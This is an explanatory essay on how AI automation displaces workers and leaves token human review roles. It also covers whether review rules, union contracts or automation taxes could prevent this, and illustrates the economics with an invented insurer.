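# AI replacement of workers, token human roles, and whether employment rules can prevent them

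## How AI replaces work and what makes a human role a token one

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. Since about 2023, generative AI has let firms extend automation to reading documents, answering customers and drafting reports. Firms that automate heavily seldom replace everyone. A firm may hand nearly all of a department's work to software and keep a few employees to watch the system, sign its output or take the blame when it fails. Some of these employees do demanding work, but others hold token roles, which are jobs kept for appearance, liability or legal compliance that give the holder little real influence on the work. The difference matters for policy because many proposed protections against AI consist of requiring a person to be present.

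The Japanese technology company NEC has a division without human staff, in which 70 or 80 AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) support finance and corporate management. Motoo Nishihara, NEC's chief technology fellow, described it at a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026, as Ang (2026) reports in *NEC created a division run by AI agents*. Nishihara said he had heard that the finance division's workload had fallen to a seventh of its former size. That figure is second-hand and measures workload, not staff, and Ang reports no job cuts. Nishihara also held that responsibility can come only from people, which would give a firm a reason to keep some employees after AI has taken over their work.

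An invented insurer makes the arithmetic plain. It employs 100 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each, so claims handling costs it $6.0 million a year. An AI system can do one handler's load for $18,000. The insurer moves all 100 loads to the system, for $1.8 million, and keeps three handlers on as supervisors at their old pay, for another $180,000. Its annual cost falls to $1.98 million, about a third of what it was, and 97 people lose their jobs. (The sum leaves out severance pay, installation and the cost of mistakes, any of which could change the decision.)

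### Tasks, jobs and the three effects of automation

A job is a bundle of tasks, and software takes over tasks. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) separate four levels that people confuse in public debate: the task, such as reading a CT scan for a nodule; the job, or the tasks one worker routinely performs; the occupation, or similar jobs across employers; and the labour-market outcome, or the change in employment, pay or conditions across an occupation or sector. They object to commentary that goes straight from the first level to the last, such as the claim that radiologists will disappear because a program can read scans.

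Jobs disappear when a firm regroups the tasks that software leaves to people. An insurance claims handler reads the claim, checks the policy, asks for missing papers, estimates the loss, watches for fraud and explains refusals by phone. If software takes over four fifths of this work at an insurer with 100 handlers, each handler still has a fifth of a job, but the insurer can combine the remaining work into 20 full jobs and dismiss 80 people. Ravindran and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which workers can lose their jobs once the remaining tasks are too few or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated post.

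Economists analyse the process with the task model, which Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out in a review that builds on joint work with Daron Acemoglu. To produce anything, a firm must complete a set of tasks. Within a narrowly defined task a worker and a suitable machine are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Write *w* for the yearly wage, *a* for the amount of the task a worker completes in a year, *r* for the yearly cost of the machine and *b* for the amount the machine completes. In this simplified notation, the firm automates when

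*w* / *a* > *r* / *b*.

At the insurer *a* and *b* are both one handler's load, and the comparison is $60,000 against $18,000.

Three effects on workers follow. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks, and so of demand for the people who performed them. The productivity effect works the other way: the automated task now costs less, output can grow, and the larger output raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. The third effect is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Restrepo's equation for the wages of a group of workers has, in words, this form:

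change in wage = productivity effect + change in the mix of products − displacement effect,

with the whole adjusted for how easily workers can move to other tasks. New tasks enter separately, as a further source of demand that can offset displacement. The first two effects often arrive together. Restrepo cites a study of industrial robots in the United States in which moving an industry from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised its value added by 12.5 percent and cut its employment by 6.25 percent.

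A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. In Restrepo's model, automation lowers the real wages of the displaced group only if the workers cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost saving is small. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace workers but save little "so-so" technologies. If the insurer's AI cost $55,000 per load instead of $18,000, the insurer would still save $320,000 a year and the same 97 people would lose their jobs, but the saving would create very little demand for labour elsewhere. The result depends on competitive markets, in which savings reach buyers as lower prices. It also describes where wages eventually settle, so it leaves out what dismissed handlers lose in the meantime.

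We also can't expect the productivity effect to restore the jobs inside the firm. With three people for every 100 loads, the insurer would need about 33 times as many claims before it employed 100 people again. It might win business from rivals by cutting its premiums, and hire a little as it grew, but Restrepo warns that employment growth at firms that automate doesn't show how workers overall are affected, since much of it may come from taking jobs from firms that did not automate. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes the general point that a machine's productivity is not enough to infer the net effect on employment and wages.

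That leaves new tasks as a source of demand for labour. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) counts overseeing AI agents among the new roles that create this demand, and sometimes it surely is one. But while a firm hires a claims handler because claims need handling, it may hire someone to sign off on them only because a rule or its own lawyers require a name on the file. In that case, the firm has no use for the person's work beyond the signature and good reason to pay for as little of it as the rule permits.

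### Four roles beside an AI system

Two insurers could each report three supervisors and mean quite different jobs, because people work with AI systems in different ways. A person may do the work with AI help, as when a claims handler investigates and settles a claim and uses the system to summarise the file. A person may instead decide on AI advice, as when the system recommends a payment of $4,000 and the handler accepts, changes or rejects the figure. The system may also settle claims by itself while a supervisor monitors it and can intervene. Finally, a person may only sign off on claims the system has already settled, because payments cannot go out without human approval.

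Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied more than 20 companies, most of them large and established, between 2023 and 2025, and found workers shifting from carrying out tasks to supervising them. They compare this with the machinist who once operated a mill by hand and now oversees one that follows a program. The quality of such jobs varies widely. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who tend automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs.

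"Human in the loop" usually refers to any arrangement in which a person must review, approve or be able to override what an automated system does, which is too broad. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting these arrangements by the person's causal role and reserving the phrase for a "gate", a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any decision. A person who watches a process that runs by default, and can stop or change it, is a "switch", or "human on the loop". A small design detail can determine which role a person has. A reviewer is a gate if the system acts only once they approve, but a switch if it acts unless they veto within a set time.

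If the person stays at home for a day, claims pile up where a handler decides on advice or where a person only signs, but they go out as usual where a supervisor monitors. By this measure the signer matters as much as the decider and much more than the monitor, which is plainly wrong as a guide to who influences the work. Baum and Laux likewise conclude that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement can hold up decisions but does not oversee them, and that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better. They find the same confusion in European law. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a restriction that, as worded, a perfunctory approval can avoid, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

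Signatures are also unreliable evidence because they can follow work done mostly by AI or mostly by a person. In India, an accountant signs at the end of both bookkeeping and audits, but Ravindran and colleagues class the bookkeeping as work in which AI does most of the tasks and the audit as work in which the human remains the primary driver. They report that AI tools increasingly do routine bookkeeping and leave the accountant largely to validate the result, while only a chartered accountant may certify audited accounts, because the liability for a wrong certification is severe.

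### Four tests of a token role

Whether a human role is a token one depends mostly on four conditions of the work. The job title and the person's place in the process are not enough to decide it.

To have more than a token role, a human reviewer must first have the authority to say no. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present, and Article 26 as requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. But regulators and clients alike will find it hard to verify from outside whether someone is able to override the system. The EU has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 in the sectors where they matter most to employment.

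The supervision ratio, the amount of automated work that one person oversees, determines how much time each case gets. Each of the insurer's three supervisors covers the former load of 33 handlers. If they must approve every claim, one that used to take a handler an hour now gets less than two minutes. If they instead choose only three claims in every 100 to review, they can spend the full hour on each. The payroll is the same either way, but supervisors who must approve every claim are close to being signatories, while those who review a selection may be real monitors, provided they can act on what they find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that control of each case degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

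The human reviewer must also be able to judge the AI's work. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, Armstrong and Shah found, the person who checks AI-drafted documents for a drug approval has to be an expert in the field, because a novice could not tell whether the draft was sound. A firm can lose this ability without deciding to. The Conversation's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (2026) describes overloaded expert reviewers who may resign and be replaced by junior colleagues, who are more likely to trust the output and approve it quickly. The insurer faces a slower version of the problem. Its three supervisors can judge claims because they once handled them, but it no longer employs anyone who is learning to do that work.

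The last test is whether workers are penalized for refusing a system's recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a design principle that workers with throughput targets should be able to override a system without harming their careers. A supervisor with full authority on paper has little in practice if using it lowers a bonus based on the number of claims closed. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, notes that an early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have prohibited performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendation. The later version kept the "unimpeded authority" to override but dropped the ban on such metrics.

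Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for lacking another. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the person must also be motivated to keep doing so. An expert with no time is no better placed to intervene than a novice with plenty of it. Each condition is a matter of degree, though, and most real jobs will fall somewhere between a token role and an effective one.

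A lack of refusals doesn't prove that a supervisor's role is token. A supervisor who approves everything may have stopped checking, or may be carefully checking a system that is nearly always right. To tell the two apart, a firm can include cases it knows to be wrong and see whether the supervisor catches them, or audit a sample of the approvals.

A person who fails all four tests may still be useful to the firm as someone to blame. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes reviewers who remain responsible on paper while they rely too heavily on the machine. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Khan, writing from the side of labour, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The worker absorbs the blame when the system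 fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

### The rules and the three positions

Governments, and in some cases unions through their contracts, can respond with several kinds of rule:

- A disclosure rule obliges a firm to reveal that it uses AI, or whether a person reviews the output.
- A human review rule requires a person to check or make a decision in which AI plays a part.
- A replacement ban forbids a firm to use AI in place of a named kind of worker or for a named task.
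- A minimum staffing rule fixes how many people a firm must employ per machine, vehicle, patient or site.
- Dismissal protection limits when, how and at what cost an employer may end a job.
- An automation tax charges a firm for each task or job it moves from a person to a machine, while a subsidy pays it to keep or hire people.

These rules do different things, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of another. A human review rule, even a strict one of the kind that some US states have begun to write, governs what the remaining workers do, not how many remain. The insurer could give its three supervisors authority, time, training and security, pass every test above, and still have dismissed 97 people. A minimum staffing rule has the opposite weakness, because an employer could comply by keeping 50 people on the payroll with nothing to do but sign.

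There are three main positions in the debate. The first is to require firms to keep people in the work, through human review rules, replacement bans and minimum staffing. Khan reports that unions and labour advocates regard legal guarantees of a human in the loop as a vital protection against job loss. The second is to slow or tax automation, so that firms replace people later, or only where the saving is large. The third is to let firms automate freely and to protect the incomes of those who lose by it. At the insurer, this would mean accepting the three supervisors and arguing instead about who receives the $4.02 million a year that the firm saves.

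## The case for rules that keep people in the work

The demand that firms keep people in the work comes mostly from trade unions and the researchers who work with them. Few of them want to ban the technology. *An Alternative Vision for the Future of Tech and Work*, from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, analysed 19 statements on technology by 17 unions and worker organisations and found that none called for an outright ban on AI. The organisations asked for people to make hiring and firing decisions, for bargaining over whether and how an employer introduces a system, and for a share of the gains. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, is more hostile than most, and in 2024 called for an immediate pause on new AI in health care.

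### What people notice, and what they are owed

Hospitals use software that estimates how sick a patient is, largely from the patient's record. In *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, National Nurses United objects that nurses can rarely update that record as things happen, so the software often works from late or incomplete data. The software also tends to miss signs a nurse picks up at the bedside, such as the smell of a patient's breath or a change in skin tone or manner.

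Periop Leader (2024) reports some results from the union's survey of nurses on this. About half said their employers used algorithms to help determine how much care patients need, and 69 percent of them said the computer's assessments did not match their own. Among the 12 percent whose hospitals automated the handover between shifts, 48 percent said the reports missed critical information. The survey is the union's own, and it doesn't show whether the nurses or the computers were right. Finding out would require comparing both sets of assessments with what happened to the patients.

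The argument holds even if nurses are less accurate than software, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose a system misses 10 of every 100 patients who are getting worse, and a nurse working alone misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same patient in only 2 of every 100 cases. The benefit shrinks if the nurse looks at the screen first and starts to miss the same patients as the system, and using both will also raise more false alarms than using one. Still, the benefit is a reason to keep a person checking even after the system has become more accurate.

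A different argument, based on dignity, would hold even if the system made no mistakes. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million union members: "We cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". On this view, someone who loses a livelihood is owed a decision by a person who can hear an explanation and answer for the result. The federation sponsored the bill, which aims to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. McNerney, who wrote the bill, gave a more practical reason in Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California*. He said a manager can see how a worker is productive despite missing certain metrics.

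A right to a human decision would not by itself save jobs, since a manager could carefully consider each of the insurer's 97 dismissals and still sign them all. The federation therefore also argues that in some occupations the public is owed a person doing the job. Gonzalez told Capitol Weekly that the federation aims to identify professions where replacing people would be inappropriate and to bring bills to protect them. One such bill, to stop California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, had met no opposition by August 2026.

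### Worse jobs without job cuts

Unions also object to what AI does to the jobs that remain. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) uses "augmentation-washing" to mean describing a system as a partner to workers when it automates their work or makes it worse. Fox and Shorey adapt the term from "greenwashing", the use of friendly branding to hide environmental harm. Their main example is Amazon. According to internal documents obtained by The New York Times, the company planned to automate 75 percent of its US warehouse and logistics operations, which could let it avoid hiring as many as 600,000 people by 2033. Amazon sought to avoid the words "automation" and "AI" and spoke of "cobots", or collaborative robots. Engineers coined that term in the 1990s for machines that lent strength to a worker who stayed in charge. Fox and Shorey argue that in many of today's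 systems the worker assists the machine, standing by to clear jams and handle exceptions.

Pay can fall in the same way. A skilled job combines many judgements, but an employer who can break it into steps and have software direct each one no longer needs someone who can do the whole job. In a statement to the US Senate, Castillo, then executive director of National Nurses United, said that hospitals were already using AI to replace registered nurses with cheaper staff who follow algorithmic instructions. This might not change the number of people on the ward. Fox and Shorey describe a similar pattern among copywriters who lost permanent jobs to AI and then found contract or gig work rewriting its output.

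Workers lose bargaining power when their work requires less skill, because a threat to strike is weaker when others can do the work from instructions. Vincent, in *Augmentation is a data flow problem*, adds that workers who use a helpful AI system leave detailed records of how they do the job, and that an employer or AI company can train the next system on those records. A tool that augments workers today could therefore make them easier to replace later. Vincent bases this prediction on how AI systems improve with data, and it will matter most in work where such data are still scarce. Monitoring can weaken workers more directly. Steffens told a committee of the US House of Representatives that corporations routinely scan workers' emails for terms that might indicate union organising.

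An employer who accepts all of this may still be unable to act on it alone. A rival that kept its 100 handlers would pay about three times as much for claims handling as the automated insurer. If customers can't see the difference in how the two firms treat claims, the rival will lose them to lower premiums. National Nurses United describes a similar "race to the bottom" among hospitals. A common rule removes this disadvantage because every competitor bears the same cost. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, wants such a rule for robotaxis. Its president, Sean O'Brien, has called for the federal government to require a safety driver in each one, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

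The rule has to cover all competitors, though. Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone warn in *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that firms can move AI-intensive operations to the jurisdictions with the weakest rules. A taxi has to operate in the city it serves, but an insurer can process claims almost anywhere, so the argument from competition supports national rules for drivers better than for office workers.

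### Why advocates distrust weak review

The same advocates often harshly criticize the mildest rules made in their name. Khan reports that some bills excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document in any way, so even a cursory look is enough. Firms can also reassure the public that a human is involved while they push workers into merely watching an automated process. National Nurses United also fears that nurses could lose their licences over a model's error if neither the hospital nor the software company accepts liability.

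Supporters of these rules want human reviewers to have the power to overrule AI systems. Khan groups a set of US bills under the heading "worker-in-command", many of which would give workers the right to "reject, modify, and override" a system's output. National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) claims a right to override AI when clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline or dismissal. Other bills go further and require reviewers to gather evidence independently, which would help keep them from repeating the system's mistakes.

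Doctors have disputed the need for some of these rules. George Soares of the California Medical Association told Capitol Weekly that its members had not seen hospitals directing staff to follow whatever an AI tool recommends, and that giving nurses a right to override the tool could undermine the attending physician, who is normally in charge of a patient's care. The second objection is serious because a doctor may have endorsed the tool's recommendation, in which case a nurse who overrides it also overrides the doctor.

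Fox and Shorey want workers and their unions to lead the redesign of tasks before an employer buys a system, and they want employers to show benefits that workers have confirmed. Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with traditional "effects bargaining", in which a union negotiates severance pay and some retraining after the technology has removed the jobs.

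### What unions have won by contract

Contracts show how much of this unions can get. Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center compiled *Negotiating Tech*, an inventory of technology provisions in more than 500 union contracts. She told Malone, in *Automation meets arbitration*, that the provisions now often focus on process: notice before a system arrives, information about how it works and a formal role in discussions. Some also provide retraining or job protections, or bar employers from blaming workers for a system's errors.

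Most union members may have no such clause, or may not know they have one. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) draws on an early 2025 survey of 1,634 union members. About 38 percent reported at least one provision on automated management and surveillance, most commonly a duty to notify workers, and more than 40 percent were unsure what their contract contained. Nurses' unions are among those negotiating for notice of these tools and limits on them. Such terms protect consultation and working conditions, but a hospital could honour them while employing fewer nurses. To protect the number of nurses, National Nurses United looks to minimum staffing rules and has campaigned for a federal law on staffing ratios, as Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* reports.

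The Transport Workers Union has won some of the strongest terms. Fox and Shorey describe contracts that let workers veto certain autonomous technologies and bar employers from laying off bus operators and mechanics, or cutting their wages, because of new technology. Such a clause protects current workers, but the workforce can still shrink unless the contract also requires the employer to replace those who retire. Port and rail unions have gone further, with agreements on how machines and crews are staffed. In Pennsylvania, a local of the Service Employees International Union won limits on surveillance, transparency requirements, training and a commitment that AI will augment workers' roles, but none of these terms sets a number of jobs.

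Screenwriters have both kinds of protection, in separate parts of one contract. Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ratified the current version in April 2026, and it runs until 1 May 2030. The AI terms, which date mostly from the guild's 2023 strike and appear in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), protect credit and pay:

- Text produced by AI does not count as literary material. A studio that hands a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay must treat the writer as its first author, and can't pay only a rewrite fee.
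- A studio must tell writers if material it gives them contains AI-generated text, and can't require them to use AI.
- Since 2026, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

Common Dreams argues that these terms remove the economic incentive to replace writers, and the ban on cheap rewrites does plausibly remove much of it. A different clause sets a minimum number of writers. According to WGA's summary of the 2023 contract, a series that a studio has ordered must have at least three writers for six episodes or fewer, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless one writer writes every episode. The 2026 contract kept those numbers and extended a separate requirement to employ two writers during production to more shows. Because the minimum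 applies to each series, it can't help when studios make fewer series, and WGA says the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs.

Film and television performers face a more literal form of replacement. Their contract uses the term "synthetic" for an AI-generated character that looks like a real actor but is not an identifiable person. The contract, negotiated by their union, SAG-AFTRA, runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to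 arbitration, where damages may exceed what an actor would have earned.

This clause comes close to a replacement ban, but its force depends on arbitrators. The two sides left "significant additional value" undefined, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract also treats a digital replica of a real performer as a possible form of human performance, and a producer must show that a synthetic performer adds value beyond what a replica could. Performers have rights to consent and pay when a studio uses their replica, but the studio may need them on set for less time. The clause therefore protects performers' control and income more firmly than their days of work.

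### The right to work

Only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union, so most would need such protections from the state. Some advocates hold that states already owe workers these protections. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, guarantees a right to freely chosen work in Article 6 and a right to just and favourable conditions of work in Article 7. The UN committee responsible for the covenant regards these as binding duties that require active measures. Santoro and Stone argue that, in the case of AI, this means a state may not passively allow automation to displace workers. They say it must fund retraining, help people find new work, and pass and enforce laws against abuses such as unfair dismissals triggered by opaque systems.

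The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so the country is not bound by it. American companies must still obey the laws of countries that have put the covenant's guarantees into force. Even where it is binding, the covenant only partly supports the labour movement's case. The duties that Santoro and Stone derive from it require some action, but a government could meet many of them through retraining and income support while the insurer kept its three supervisors. Santoro and Stone propose a fund for wage-loss insurance and re-employment services.

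### Jobs kept at others' expense

If a law made the insurer keep its 97 handlers, the people who went without the savings from automation might well be the policyholders, many of whom may earn less than a claims handler. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly argues that the federation's bill on dismissals would "drive up costs for consumers and employers", and that a bill on nurses' judgement would reduce patients' access to useful technology. Malone quotes Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, as predicting that unions' efforts to limit AI-driven productivity would slow wage growth. Atkinson wants unions to press for better programmes for displaced workers instead.

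Advocates reply that the savings may never reach the public. Brookings' *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks* argues that firms' incentives to cut labour costs are artificially inflated, and warns of too many "so-so" uses of AI, which concentrate the gains and spread the costs. Those costs include regional decline and other harms from job loss, which the firm that dismisses people does not pay for. In nursing, the union makes a more direct case by citing research that links fewer patients per nurse to lower mortality, which would mean that patients benefit from the staffing they pay for.

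The reply is convincing where the worker adds something the machine lacks, as a nurse at the bedside probably does. It is much weaker for a token role, which costs the public money and protects only its holder. The complaint about who receives the savings is also an argument for sharing them, and a government can do that without keeping anyone in a particular job. Some unionists want this too. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and officer of a teachers' union local, told Truthout (2026) that unions should go beyond regulating AI and push for full employment, universal income policies or both.

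## The economic case for slowing or taxing automation

Some economists argue that firms automate too much, even setting fairness aside, because they don't count the costs that automation imposes on other people. This would give governments a reason to slow automation, as well as to decide who gets the savings. Economists call such an uncounted cost an externality. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the cost, known as a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. Economists disagree about what the uncounted cost of automation consists of, and the size of the tax depends on the answer.

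### Dismissed workers as lost customers

When a firm dismisses a worker, it also takes away a customer's income. Falk and Tsoukalas call this problem the AI layoff trap and use it to argue for an automation tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites their argument as part of a recent shift from taxing robots to taxing AI.

Their model has *N* identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each firm must complete a fixed set of tasks, and in the basic version a person and an AI system produce the same output from a task. The person costs *w* and the system costs *c*, so automating a task saves the firm

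*s* = *w* − *c*.

The person who did the task loses *w* in pay but recovers a share *η* of it, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore costs the firms, taken together,

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. The worker used to buy from all *N* firms, so the firm that automated the task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss.

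Automation also gets harder as a firm moves on to work that suits AI less well. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, converting the next one costs an extra *kα*. The firm stops when the saving no longer exceeds this conversion cost plus its own part of the lost sales, that is, when *s* = *kα* + *ℓ*/*N*. It therefore automates the share

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and automate only

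(*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

Suppose five firms each have 100 workloads and the invented insurer's costs of $60,000 per load for a person and $18,000 for AI (*c* = 0.3*w*). Suppose also that workers spend half their income with these firms (*λ* = 0.5) and recover 30 percent of lost pay (*η* = 0.3), and that converting the last load would cost $60,000 (*k* = *w*). Automating a load then saves $42,000 and reduces the five firms' combined sales by $21,000, of which the automating firm loses only $4,200. Each firm therefore automates 63 loads and earns $132,300 more than it would without automation. If each automated only 35, the best number for the five together, it would earn $367,500 more than without automation.

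More competition makes excessive automation worse. A monopolist with the same costs would stop at 35 loads because it would bear the full loss of sales itself. With two firms, each would automate between 52 and 53, and with fifty, each would automate about 69. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect excessive automation to be greatest in industries with many small competitors, not in those that a few technology companies dominate. The model also formalizes the unions' complaint that an employer who wants to hold back can't do so alone. In the extreme case, where conversion costs nothing and lost sales exceed the saving, every firm automates everything and earns less than if none had.

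### Why other remedies leave a gap

Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies and find that only a tax on automation closes the whole gap. Applied to the five firms, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share with the highest joint profit | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 |
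| Retraining that doubles recovered pay to 60% | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| All profits shared with workers | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% (members) | 35% | 7 |
| Tax of $16,800 per automated load | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates its next load, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. It still raises living standards, and Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result doesn't apply to every design of basic income. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because a firm that keeps 75 cents of each dollar of profit still earns the most at 63 loads.

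Retraining reduces the harm itself, because workers who find decent jobs keep spending. It would close the gap only if they recovered all their pay, but in the past displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses. If they earned more than before, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

Private agreements can narrow the gap but are hard to sustain. Each firm gains by automating more than it promised, its rivals can't easily see how much it has automated, and undoing the investment after they find out is expensive. A union that bargains for severance pay makes automation more expensive and replaces some of the lost spending. However, much of the remaining harm falls on the owners of other firms, who aren't part of the negotiation.

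The tax works because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.28*w* per task in the example. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would raise *η* and so reduce the tax needed later. If only one country imposed the tax, the automated work might move abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, as in carbon policy.

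### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that workers spend half their pay at the same five firms, which fits a company town better than an insurance market. If they spent 2 percent of their income on insurance, the gap would shrink to about one percentage point and the correcting tax to $672. The rest of the lost spending would reduce sales in other industries, which Falk and Tsoukalas count as a reason to think that a single-sector model understates the problem. But in a model of the whole economy, what happens to the money that firms save matters more.

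In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. The gap remains when Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits there. If owners spent half, each firm would automate about 58 loads, still far above 35.

The assumption of fixed output is more damaging. Since the firms produce the same quantity however much they automate, a fall in spending means the same goods sell for less, and the remaining customers gain part of what the firms lose. Falk and Tsoukalas measure the damage in wages and profits and leave this gain out, although they acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI is more productive. So the 35 percent figure is the best outcome for the firms' joint profit, but not necessarily for society. Fixed output also rules out the productivity effect, since firms can't sell more as their costs fall.

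The model also leaves out any policy that replaces lost demand. A central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls, and a government can spend more. If they replaced all the lost spending as layoffs happened, *ℓ* would be zero and the gap would disappear. A basic income doesn't do this because it doesn't rise with layoffs. The trap is therefore more plausible in a fast, broad wave of layoffs than in a slow one that policy can offset. The clearest sign of it would be falling profits in industries with mass layoffs. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not reached the scale needed to see this, and they present the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

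### Workers who cannot borrow

Another argument for slowing automation doesn't depend on a shortage of customers. Suppose a dismissed claims handler earns $30,000 a year for three years and then finds a job at $50,000. Few lenders will let her borrow against the later pay while her income is low, so she has to cut her spending sharply. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms don't take this hardship into account. A firm uses the market interest rate to weigh savings now against savings later, but the worker values income in her worst years far more than that rate implies. Slower automation leaves her more income when she needs it most, but it lowers later output.

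Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to US data, including the path of wages in different occupations since 1980. The best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent, and the overall gain is 0.20 percent. These effects are modest, and the estimates are based on decades of industrial and office automation. If AI displaced people faster than earlier machines did, or left them fewer other jobs to move to, the case for delay would be stronger.

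In principle, a government that could give displaced workers enough money at the right time would not need the tax. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can do this. They calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average automated worker to help as much as the tax does, at a total cost far beyond the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by trade. Their argument depends on what governments are willing to spend, so someone who expects more generous transfers has less reason to slow automation.

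### Why well-paid jobs become targets

Firms may also automate the wrong jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study jobs that pay "rents", meaning wages above what the same worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules or employers who pay extra to keep staff motivated, but not from higher pay for scarce skills or dangerous work. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the full wage, rent included, but the cost to society of keeping a worker in the job is what that worker could produce elsewhere.

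Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016 displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives. If the same were true of the claims handlers, they could earn about $44,400 elsewhere. An AI system that cost $50,000 per handler's workload would save the insurer $10,000 on each, but society would spend $50,000 to free a person whose next job is worth $44,400. Firms automate wastefully in this way because the wage premium inflates the apparent saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of well-paid jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation, leaving a net gain of only 0.3 to 1.3 percent over the 36 years.

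The estimates rely on indirect signs of rents, such as pay differences between industries for similar workers, low quit rates and the drop in pay after a job loss. Some of those pay differences may reflect skills that the data miss. The argument also applies less to cheap AI. At $18,000 per load, the system costs far less than the $44,400 a handler could earn elsewhere, so using it saves real resources even though each handler loses $15,600 a year.

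This finding is awkward for the labour movement. Rents may justify a policy to protect well-paid jobs, but a contract or licence that raises pay gives the employer more reason to automate unless it also restricts automation.

### How large a tax, and for how long

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) make a case based on inequality. They assume that a government can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are. If it gives low earners generous help, better-paid workers can cut their hours and claim it too. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap between routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, who benefit from robots. The government can then give routine workers more help before non-routine workers find it worthwhile to cut their hours to claim it.

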